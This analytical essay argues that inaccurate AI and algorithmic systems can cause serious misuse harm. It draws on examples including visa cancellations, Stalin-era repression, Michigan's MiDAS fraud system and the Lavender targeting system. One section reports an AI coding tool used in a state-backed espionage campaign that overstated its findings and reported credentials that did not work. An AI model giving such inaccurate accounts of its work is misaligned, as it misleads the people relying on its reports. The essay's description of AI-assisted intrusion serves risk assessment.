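# When low accuracy fails to reduce misuse harm from AI capabilities

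## Why an unreliable AI system is thought to be less dangerous

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as matching faces, predicting who will commit a crime or giving instructions for laboratory work. People who assess the risks of a capability ask whether somebody could use it to wrong others, and often how well it works. They tend to judge a capability less dangerous when it makes many mistakes, reasoning that a tool that works poorly will work poorly for wrongdoers too. Lowering an estimate of misuse risk for this reason is called discounting for unreliability. The discount is sound for some harms, but others result from the mistakes themselves, and an assessor who applies it to those can miss most of the damage.

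An inaccurate voice recognition tool did a good deal of damage in the United Kingdom, where immigrants must show that they know English. One way to do so was the Test of English for International Communication, which the testing organisation ETS administers. To catch people who had sent somebody else to sit the test, ETS used the software to look for the same voice on several recordings. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious over three years. Two ETS staff members had to agree before a flagged result became invalid, yet reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and marked the rest as questionable. ETS passed the list of invalid tests to the government, which cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. Hoffmann attributes the harm to failed human oversight, probably because the reviewers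 trusted the software too much, and does not class it as misuse. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone meant to harm the test-takers. Still, software that flags nearly everyone can hardly tell cheats from honest candidates, and its inaccuracy did not protect the honest ones.

### Terms and a worked example

The deployer is the person or institution that uses an AI system and acts on its output. In the visa case, ETS ran the software and the government acted on the results, so they shared the role. The developer, who builds the system, may be a different party.

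Misuse is the use of a system to wrong people, whether or not its outputs are correct. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and excludes accidents and incompetent use. This definition depends on intent and doesn't mention accuracy, so it covers an official who deliberately harms someone with a tool they know is broken, but not an agency that carelessly trusts such a tool.

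A system that sorts people can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the system flags who lacks the property it looks for, such as an honest candidate with a suspicious recording. A false negative is a person who has the property but whom the system misses. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the property, and recall is the share of people with the property whom the system flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the deployer acts. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more real targets, so deployers set it according to how much each kind of error matters to them. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the property is in the screened population.

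Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 people for a characteristic that 100 of them have, using a system that is right 99% of the time for both those who have it and those who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 99%. Precision is 99 divided by 10,098, or about 1%, so the system flags 101 innocent people for every target it finds. The reason is that the innocent group is so large that 1% of it swamps the targets. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

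precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If 100,000 of the million people had the property instead of 100, the same system would flag 99,000 of them and 9,000 others, and its precision would rise to about 92%. With only 100 targets, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the flags to be correct. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how precision depends on the number of targets and the false positive rate. With 100 targets, a system that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.99% of the population, making it more accurate than the 99% system even though it found no targets.

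By the same calculation, if one in ten candidates had cheated on the English tests and the software had caught all of them, about 10% of its flags would have been correct, which is only slightly better than choosing recordings at random.

Language models and image generators mostly do not sort people, and they make different kinds of errors, such as wrong instructions, invented facts and programs that do not run. Their reliability is how often the output does what the user wanted. The argument that unreliable systems are less dangerous is meant to cover both these systems and those that sort people, which causes some of its problems.

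### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The deployer wants correct outputs.
2. Harm reaches victims only through correct outputs.
3. Errors cost the deployer something.
4. A deployer who sees the errors will stop, or will never start.

If all four conditions hold, a capability that makes more errors is less open to misuse. A thief who uses software to guess passwords is a good example. The thief wants passwords that open accounts. A wrong guess takes nothing from the account's owner, wastes the thief's time and may set off an alarm. If the software keeps failing, the thief will look for another way in.

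Risk analysts commonly work with an estimate of this form:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds.

Unreliability can lower an estimate of expected harm in two ways. If only correct outputs do harm, errors make an attack less likely to succeed. If errors also have consequences bad enough to deter people, they make an attempt less likely. Suppose an analyst gives a group a 20% chance of attempting an attack and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries, with 1,000 victims if it succeeds. The expected number of victims is 20. If the group's tool is so poor that both chances halve, the expected number falls to 5, a quarter of the original estimate. An analyst who is wrong about the deployer's motives will get both reductions wrong.

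In the same formula, the harm from the screening system depends heavily on what "success" means. If it means finding one of the 100 targets, the harm doesn't include the 9,999 innocent people. They count, if at all, as a burden on the deployer, whose officers must investigate about 102 people for each target they find, and an analyst who reasons from the four premises will find that burden reassuring. But if the government cancels the visa of everyone the system flags, those 9,999 people make up 99% of the people harmed. To count them, an assessment would have to add the harm from wrong outputs to the product of the three factors.

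The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that only correct outputs cause harm. The other three premises are about the deployer, and any one of them can fail on its own. The last, for instance, assumes that the deployer will notice the errors. Hoffmann describes an Arkansas programme that provided home care for people with disabilities and used an algorithm to set each person's hours. Mistakes in how the algorithm handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy produced wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Nobody there meant harm. The case is relevant because the errors were frequent and affected people outside the agency, yet for a long time they did not stop the agency from using the algorithm.

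An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a more general version of the last two premises. It treats AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and argues that before anyone trusts a system with consequential decisions, "it would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". For example, a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned immediately. This argument is about AI that misreads its instructions, not about misuse. The essay lists mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, because those come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends.

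The essay also includes an example that counts against stretching its point too far. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when the company validated it internally. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results relied on information that would not exist when the tool was needed. Hospitals adopted this unreliable tool even though they have every reason to want correct predictions and are harmed by wrong ones.

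### Where developers rely on it

AI companies rarely state the argument outright. The clearest instance is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which assesses whether Gemini 3 Pro came close to a set of dangerous capability levels. One of these concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company tests for it partly with multiple-choice questions. It assumes that "lower scores provide an indirect signal of reduced likelihood" that the model could help a threat actor, meaning somebody who intends harm, to cause it. The company does not treat a high score as proof of danger, because the knowledge tested is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

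Besides those scores, Google DeepMind based its decision on open questions, expert attempts to extract harmful information, outside testers and a laboratory trial. It used each to judge whether the model gave "uplift", meaning help beyond what a person could get from the web. It concluded that the model had not reached the level at which it would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Much of its reasoning was that the answers, though mostly accurate, lacked novelty and detail. But the model's unreliability also counted in its favour, because the experts who probed it found that its answers in biology, chemistry and radiology did not supply "correct multi-step pathways".

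Google DeepMind was more cautious about what to conclude from a poor score on cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older set of hard tasks, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but the model had passed an earlier alert threshold, and the company kept its protective measures in place. An update to the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), with an addition from April 2026, introduced a further tier of "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, but the framework still sorts models by what they can do.

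Other developers compare models in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, lists "relative capability assessments" among common methods. For example, a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older one it already judged safe enough to release, and uses the result to infer the new model's relative risk. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 reported a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. A version without safeguards "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Anthropic published this result alongside a separate finding that the finished model refused such tasks.

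Hoffmann recommends that anyone judging a model's propensity for misuse ask whether it can perform a malicious task at all and, if so, how well. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers can reduce misuse by deliberately training models to do badly at tasks useful for it. OpenAI, for example, removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. When Anderljung and Hazell discuss governments, they write of AI that would "improve the efficacy of repressive domestic surveillance campaigns", so the danger they describe comes from a system that works. They do not say that a system that works badly would be harmless.

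Nobody in this group states all four premises, so the full argument is a reconstruction of what such reasoning requires. Most of these documents also assume that the misuser is a criminal or terrorist who must get something to work. Hoffmann is wary of relying on capability at all. A review of more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, led Hoffmann to conclude that risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities, and that much of the damage came from narrow, single-purpose systems. These cases are good evidence that weak systems can do serious harm, although the database draws on press reports and does not show how common each kind of harm is.

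### Harms that need a working product

Treating an unreliable AI system as less dangerous is justified when misusers can cause harm only if they end up with something that works. Anderljung and Hazell point out that designing a toxin matters only if someone can then produce and distribute it, so a failure at any later stage prevents the harm.

Errors matter more in tasks with many steps. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 35% of the time. At 80% a step, it completes the task about 11% of the time. A model can therefore do well on single questions and still be of little use for a long procedure.

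The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The researchers set five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions on how to proceed. The people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

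The main measure was whether a participant finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps before they stopped.

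Errors seem to have played a part. In the DNA assembly task, Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but asked for the right ones about as often. In this setting, a wrong answer didn't help the participant and wouldn't have injured anyone outside the room.

The trial does not show that AI help is worthless to such people, because so few participants in either group finished that it could not have detected a moderate effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, and their best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI hindered people) to 2.62. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the models' mistakes from other things that make laboratory work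 hard for beginners, such as handling skills that text cannot convey. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Models have also improved since. By July 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with a basic technical education. The company called this classification cautious, because it is hard to be fully confident whether a model meets that threshold. In September 2026 TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a risk report in which the company accepted that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors. An assessor who lowered a risk estimate because mid-2025 models made errors would have to reassess it for each new generation.

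How much an AI system's errors hinder a misuser also depends on how quickly the misuser can spot a mistake and try again. In the ten-step task with an 80% chance of success at each step, suppose the misuser sees at once when a step has failed and can attempt each step up to three times. The chance of completing all ten steps then rises from 11% to about 92%. Retrying is much easier on computer networks, where a misuser can quickly tell whether a stolen password works, than in a laboratory, where a failed culture may take days to show.

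Hackers have already used an unreliable AI system to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the coding tool Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The AI also overstated its findings, reported obtaining passwords and other credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check everything, and Anthropic called these errors "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

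Three of the four premises largely hold in this case. The hackers wanted real access, fabricated passwords did not give it to them, and checking the model's output took them time, but they did not stop. In one sequence Anthropic described, the model worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next move. Those minutes don't include all the time lost on false leads, but the burden was evidently light enough for the group to continue. The campaign ended because Anthropic noticed it and banned the accounts. Despite the errors, Anthropic concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had dropped substantially. The errors reduced what the hackers could do with the tool, so it would be right to take some account of them when estimating risk, but wrong to have expected no attempt because of them.

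### Wrong results used on purpose

The hackers and the laboratory novices both needed accurate output from their AI systems. Much has also been written about harm from AI errors, but it mostly describes people who trusted the systems. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that inflated claims about AI expose the public to systems that do not perform as promised. In that account, the harm starts with a mistaken belief about what the system can do. Hoffmann classifies misuse as an intentional cause of AI harm, and errors, malfunctions and bias as unintentional causes. Hoffmann acknowledges that this is a simplification, because intent comes in degrees, some deployers recklessly disregard harm they could easily have foreseen, and several causes can operate at once. In doubtful cases, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintended unless there was evidence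 otherwise.

David Karpf, who studies digital politics, found the same division in a student's essay on Palantir, a company that sells data analysis to police forces and armies. The student argued that Palantir was evil because it helped the state watch and target people, and also that its products did not work. Karpf pressed the student to choose between these claims because they are "fundamentally different criticisms". If the products work, the question is whether anyone should be doing these things at all, whereas if they do not, the problems are error and a show of mathematical certainty that shields the institutions from scrutiny. Karpf is right that the two criticisms call for different remedies, but the student may have been consistent in making both, because an institution that wants cover for its actions can get it from a product that does not work.

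NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without a checklist that includes this division. Under "broader impacts", NeurIPS asks authors to consider harms that could arise when the technology works correctly in its intended use, when it is used as intended but "gives incorrect results", and when it is misused, intentionally or not. NeurIPS (2022) gave authors the same list, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language technology conferences, uses nearly the same words.

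The NeurIPS list of harms is better than many because it includes incorrect results as a separate source of harm, but only when the system is used "as intended". It has no clear place for a deployer who knows that the results are wrong and acts on them anyway. Misuse is a broad enough category to include this case, but nothing in the wording would bring it to mind. The layout of the form makes authors even less likely to think of it. NeurIPS asks about performance under a separate heading, "limitations", where its example is a face recognition system that does badly with blurred pictures or in low light. An author can report that weakness there as a technical shortcoming and then, when asked about misuse eight questions later, imagine someone for whom the system works.

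## Deployers who do not bear the cost of errors

A password thief loses something when the system makes an error, but a government that cancels an innocent person's visa may lose nothing, because the visa holder bears the loss. A deployer in that position can benefit from a system that is wrong nearly every time, and a less accurate system can even harm more people than a more accurate one.

### How accurate a flag has to be

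Suppose a system flags someone who has a probability *p* of being a real target. Let *b* be what the deployer gains by acting against a real target (not the base rate, as in the formula for precision), and let *c* be what the deployer itself loses by acting against an innocent person. If doing nothing brings neither gain nor loss, acting on the flag brings an average gain of

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

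This is above zero when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a wrong action harms the deployer (*c*) as much as a right one benefits it (*b*), acting on flags is worthwhile only when they are correct more than half the time. A court that would rather free ten guilty people than punish one innocent person has a *c* ten times as large as *b*, and needs to be about 91% sure of guilt. If *c* is only 1/200 of *b*, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the deployer still benefits on average from acting on flags that are wrong 99% of the time.

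The screening system that looked for 100 targets among a million people flagged 99 people correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so only about 1% of its flags were correct. Suppose a government gains *b* from acting on each correct flag and loses *c* from acting on each wrong one. If *c* is 1/200 of *b*, acting on every flag gains it 99*b* and loses it about 50*b*, for a net gain of about 49*b*. It would stop only if *c* rose above 1/101 of *b*. The harm to innocent people affects the decision only if they can impose a loss on the government for it.

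The same government would not act against people picked at random, because only one in 10,000 would be a target, far below its threshold. The system is inaccurate, but it raises that share to nearly 1% among the people it selects, which makes mass action worthwhile for a deployer who would otherwise have left everyone alone.

Acting also uses resources, such as an officer's time or a place in prison, whether or not the flag is correct. If this overhead is *k*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *k*) / (*b* + *c*). A government that loses nothing by punishing the innocent, but has an overhead of 1/50 of *b* per case, needs flags that are correct more than 2% of the time, so the screening system is no longer good enough. Overheads can therefore restrain a deployer who does not care about errors, but automation tends to remove them. A deployer may also profit from wrong flags, for instance by collecting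 fines from innocent people. *c* is then negative, and if the fine is larger than the overhead, the deployer gains by acting against anybody, however poor the system is.

### Indifference, ignorance and negligence

An error-indifferent deployer loses little or nothing by acting against an innocent person. Its conduct can look the same as that of a deployer who overestimates the system's accuracy, or of one who could easily have checked and didn't. The difference shows when somebody publishes the error rate. A deployer who cares about errors but didn't know the rate will stop or repair the system, while an indifferent one has no reason to change its decision.

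Negligence is harder to separate from indifference, because a deployer that does not pay for errors has little reason to look for them. Suppose a real target is worth $10,000 to the deployer, a wrong action costs it $50, and 1% of flags are correct. A perfect check would save it $50 on 99 of every 100 flags, so it would pay at most $49.50 per flag for checking and would act unchecked if checking cost more. If each wrong action instead cost the deployer $10,000, it would check every flag if a check cost less than $100, and otherwise ignore the flags.

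An agency that has never measured its error rate may therefore be acting as its incentives would lead us to expect. Its ignorance is real, but it is weak evidence that the agency would act differently if it knew the rate.

### A ruler who needs a fixed number of enemies gone

The threshold rule treats each flag as a separate decision. Some deployers instead pursue an overall goal, and a less accurate system can lead them to act more often. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2006), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, modeled such a ruler mathematically and compared the model with Stalin's terror campaigns. They published a later version as *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011).

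The population in the model consists of enemies, who would rather revolt than live under the ruler's policies, and passive citizens, who would not. Enemies make up a share α, less than half, of the population. A revolt succeeds if the share of people taking part exceeds θ, so θ is the largest share of enemies the ruler can tolerate. A ruler with firm control of the army and police has a high θ.

If α is greater than θ, the ruler has to hold elections or reduce the share of enemies by "eliminating" people, which covers execution, imprisonment and exile. Enemies hide their views, so the ruler relies on a secret police that labels every citizen as enemy or passive. Each label is correct with probability ρ, which is better than a coin toss. The share of real enemies among those labelled as enemies is then

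*s* = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)).

This is the precision of the labels, with ρ as the recall and 1 − ρ as the false positive rate.

If the ruler eliminates a share *m* of the population, all of them labelled as enemies, *sm* of those removed are real enemies. The enemies who remain are α − *sm*, in a population that has shrunk to 1 − *m*. The ruler is safe once

(α − *sm*) / (1 − *m*) = θ,

and solving for *m* gives the number that Gregory and colleagues call *m*\*:

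*m*\* = (α − θ) / (*s* − θ).

As *s* falls, the denominator shrinks and the ruler has to eliminate more people. Each innocent victim makes the ruler slightly less safe, because removing a passive citizen raises the share of enemies among those left.

Suppose that 20% of the population are enemies and that the ruler can tolerate 15%. The results for several levels of police accuracy are below. All figures except *s* are shares of the whole population.

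| Accuracy of labels (ρ) | Labelled as enemies | Real enemies among those labelled (*s*) | Eliminated (*m*\*) | Innocent people eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 75% | 35% | 43% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% | 41% | 30% |

A ruler who insists on eliminating a required number of enemies will use a less accurate tool on more people, whereas a thief with a worse tool gives up sooner. When accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the number of the ruler's innocent victims rises more than tenfold. At 60%, the ruler knowingly eliminates twice as many people as there are enemies in the country.

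The 2006 paper leaves out a limit on the formula, which is that a ruler cannot eliminate more labelled enemies than the police have labelled. In this example, *m*\* reaches that limit when accuracy is about 59%. Below that accuracy, even if the ruler eliminated everyone on the list, more than 15% of the remaining population would be enemies, too many for the ruler to be safe. Errors at this level do limit what repression can achieve, although a ruler might discover this only after eliminating some 45% of the population.

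This ruler also loses from errors. In the model, each elimination uses resources or removes labour, and the loss is the same whether the victim is an enemy or innocent. Inaccurate labels increase the ruler's losses because repression then takes more eliminations. Gregory and colleagues therefore also find an opposite effect, in which better information makes repression more attractive in the first place. A ruler who would otherwise hold elections may choose terror if the police are good at identifying enemies.

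The two results together imply that harm to innocent people does not simply rise or fall with accuracy. Suppose the ruler of the same country would hold elections rather than eliminate more than 20% of the population. Below an accuracy of about 73%, the ruler holds elections and nobody dies. Just above that accuracy, the ruler eliminates 20% of the population, including innocent people who make up 12% of the population. At 90% accuracy, innocent victims fall to 2.8% of the population. In this example, unreliability protects people only if it is severe enough to make the ruler choose elections. An assessor who knows that a system is unreliable, but not how many people the ruler is willing to eliminate, cannot tell whether the unreliability will prevent the killing.

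### Stalin's campaigns

Gregory and colleagues used Soviet archives that opened in the 1990s to test whether the model fits three campaigns. The first, from 1930 to 1932, targeted "kulaks", the wealthier peasants. The second, the "mass operations" of 1937 and 1938, was the core of the Great Terror and targeted vaguely defined political enemies. The third, the "national operations", began in 1937 and targeted ethnic groups such as Poles and Germans. For the first two, Moscow set limits on how many people the secret police should execute or imprison.

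| Campaign | Initial limit | Executed | Imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulaks, to May 1930 | 60,000 | 18,000 | 47,000 |
| Mass operations, 1937–38 | 269,000 | 353,000 | 320,000 |
| National operations, 1937–38 | none | 247,000 | 97,000 |

The first row leaves out deportation, which affected more than half a million families by the end of 1932. The paper also gives a higher total for the mass operations, about 767,000 victims, based on the same historians' work.

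Kulaks were fairly easy to identify by their land and livestock, and the leadership showed some concern about mistakes. It refused regional requests for higher limits, complained that officials were punishing "middle" peasants, and had the police process appeals. About a third of those arrested were executed or imprisoned. In 1937 the police had far more information, including reports from some 500,000 informants, but a much vaguer target. They received a flood of denunciations, many of them self-serving, and interrogators tortured prisoners until they named friends and acquaintances. About 85% of those arrested were executed or imprisoned, and relatives' protests, which reached the state prosecutor at a rate of 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month, met with indifference. As the model predicts, there were more victims, and more innocent ones, when the information was poorer.

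The leadership also talked openly about accepting errors. Gregory and colleagues cite two versions of a remark by Stalin about 5%. In the first, from a published collection of documents, Stalin told citizens to report anything wrong at work, even if they were right only 5% of the time. That version sets a low standard for tips, which the police could in principle check. In the second, from a history by Jörg Baberowski, Stalin said that every communist might be a hidden enemy and that the goal would be met "even if only 5 percent of those killed are truly enemies".

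Under the threshold rule, the second version means that Stalin's loss from killing an innocent person was at most 1/19 of his gain from killing an enemy. Nikolai Ezhov, who ran the secret police, told officials that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape, which implies a ratio of at most 1/10 and a threshold of about 9%. Neither figure is a measurement, but both men said they were willing to act on labels they expected to be mostly wrong, so they cannot have been merely ignorant of the errors.

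Much of the killing also stemmed from the officers' incentives, which were even more one-sided. An officer could be arrested for releasing somebody later "proven" to be an enemy, but risked little at the time by sending an innocent person to be shot. Some officers gained directly by choosing victims with large apartments, which the police then took over. Regional offices competed for higher limits, and Ezhov approved them freely. These pressures explain why the mass operations went so far beyond their initial limits, which Gregory and colleagues concede their model does not explain.

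The historical test is weak for other reasons too. Gregory and colleagues compare three campaigns in one country with a model that has three main parameters, which they infer from the same events. Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which on its own should have meant fewer victims. They argue that poorer information and a larger number of perceived enemies outweighed this, but they have no independent measure of either. They also leave out the possibility that terror creates new enemies, a political risk that could restrain a ruler. They acknowledge that the events are consistent with their model but don't prove that Stalin reasoned this way.

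The national operations are evidence against the idea that accurate identification keeps people safe. Internal passports recorded nationality, and Gregory and colleagues rate the police's information as extremely good. Because nationality was the only test of guilt, a label could almost never be wrong, yet the police executed more than 70% of the victims in the table. The claim of accuracy is doubtful, however. In the Perm region the police arrested 4,142 people in the operation against Germans, and by a later count only 390 of them were German.

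### Radio and less accurate arrests

*Transmitting Terror* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth, 2026), a larger study of the same period, examines how repression changed when state radio reached an area. Broadcasts urged listeners to watch for traitors, named the current enemies and told officials in distant places what Moscow wanted. The study combines a database of about two million victims of repression with estimates of radio signal strength in 717 counties from 1920 to 1940.

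The difficulty is that the government may have built transmitters where it already expected trouble. To get around this, the researchers relied on differences in terrain, because long-wave signals travel along the ground and carry better over some kinds than others. Soviet planners assumed a single average value for ground conditions across the country and drew coverage as plain circles, so how well a county received a broadcast depended partly on local conditions they had ignored. In 1937, for example, Kanskii county had a much stronger predicted signal than neighbouring Krasnoyarskii. Each had about 94,000 people, but the archives record 254 cases of repression in Kanskii and 64 in Krasnoyarskii.

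Across the country, a rise of one standard deviation in signal strength (a typical difference between counties) was associated with about 40% more arrests, and those arrested were about 20% more likely to be executed. Mehmood and colleagues kept both figures in a June 2026 version. Signal strength made no difference where it was too weak for anyone to make out the broadcast, as one would expect if radio itself was responsible.

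The size of the effect is uncertain. The text of the February 2026 draft multiplies an effect of 0.0081 per decibel by a standard deviation of 4.215 decibels and reports 0.34, but the correct product is about 0.034. The main results table lists an effect of 0.011 and a standard deviation of 59 decibels, which together would mean over 90% more arrests. Counties with strong signals also had more factories and universities, so the researchers had to adjust for these differences. The direction of the effect is more certain, since it stays positive under many different methods.

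The extra arrests also appear to have been less accurate. When the Soviet authorities reviewed many cases after Stalin's death, they cleared about 35% of victims in the quarter of the sample with the strongest signals, compared with about 25% in the quarter with the weakest. At the time of the arrests, though, the number of people released at sentencing did not detectably rise, even as arrests went up.

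A later exoneration may be weak evidence of innocence. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, accepts that strong-signal areas had more reversals but doubts that the people cleared were any less "guilty" than the rest. The charges were often political inventions, and the reviewing officials had their own reasons for choosing which cases to reopen. Mehmood and colleagues also call exoneration an imperfect proxy for innocence. If exoneration is at all informative, radio made repression both larger and less precise, and the loss of precision did not restrain the police. This does not confirm the elimination model, in which errors cause the extra victims, because radio could have caused both the errors and the extra victims by bringing in more denunciations and making arrests easier to organise.

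### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

A democratic government can also suffer little from its errors. In October 2013, the US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process unemployment benefits and detect fraud. It used simple rules, not machine learning. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit described "logic trees" that led to a finding of fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

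According to the claimants' case as summarised in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a fraud finding stopped benefits at once and triggered penalties automatically. Most people did not learn of the finding until it was too late to appeal, and the agency did not answer calls. It took money from wages and tax refunds. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) records that the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015, accepted three months later that there had been no fraud, and returned the money.

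The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. That figure comes from a first review of about 22,000 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count, covering 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 it had started and an investigator had then handled. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

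The investigators were of limited help, perhaps because they followed the same rules as the automated system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that even when a case was not fully automated, the agency applied logic trees that required a finding of fraud if a claimant did not respond.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they should not have had, but without intending fraud. These cases were false positives for fraud, which was the stated target and the basis for the penalties, but not for overpayment. In other cases the claimant had done nothing wrong. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Somebody who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks on benefits. Averaged wages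 played a part in 72% of reversals in one batch of cases involving staff, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Wrong findings brought in money through penalties and interest, which went into a special account that originally paid only for running the agency. *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a brief for the Michigan House of Representatives, shows that the account's annual revenue rose from $13.1 million in fiscal year 2009–10 to $61.0 million in 2015–16, with more than half of the increase coming after MiDAS began. The account's balance grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $160.1 million in 2018.

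The legislature moved $10 million from the penalty account to the general budget and allowed the account to fund job training, in part replacing money that would otherwise have come from general funds. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, wrote that being able to spend the account this way created "a perverse incentive to collect as much in penalties as possible". The main beneficiary was the state budget. The agency had less to gain because federal funds covered most of its administration, for which it drew only $1.2 million from the account in 2016–17.

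The League also wrote that the growth was "largely due to money collected wrongly from workers". Gielczyk is more careful and states that the share paid by wrongly accused people is unknown. The account also took in penalties from employers, and its revenue had been rising for years before MiDAS.

These accounts contain no evidence that officials kept the system running for the revenue. The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, while income was still high, and later reviewed the old cases. Its conduct was closer to negligence than to a deliberate policy of accusing innocent people. But the agency had no financial incentive to look for mistakes. If the only consequence of a wrong penalty is a refund when someone successfully contests it, the state breaks even on those errors and profits from the rest.

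That changed slowly. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M* reported that the agency set out to refund that amount, partly from the same penalty account. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, so a wrong finding might cost the agency more than a refund. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, who would receive more than the agency had wrongly taken from them. The settlement came more than eight years after the last automatic finding, and officials in 2013 had no particular reason to expect it, so it can have done little to restrain them. A set of 2017 laws acted more directly by cutting the penalties for fraud and barring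 the agency from charging interest on overpayments caused by its own mistakes.

### Lavender and a known error rate

Unlike Michigan's agency, which measured its errors only after the damage, the Israeli army measured the errors of a targeting system in advance and judged them acceptable, according to one investigation. Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"*, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the system, also called Lavender, rated how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

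The officers said intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved wide use of its lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. It may not have held, because the officers also said the score needed to count as a militant changed during the war, and a lower threshold would have produced more errors.

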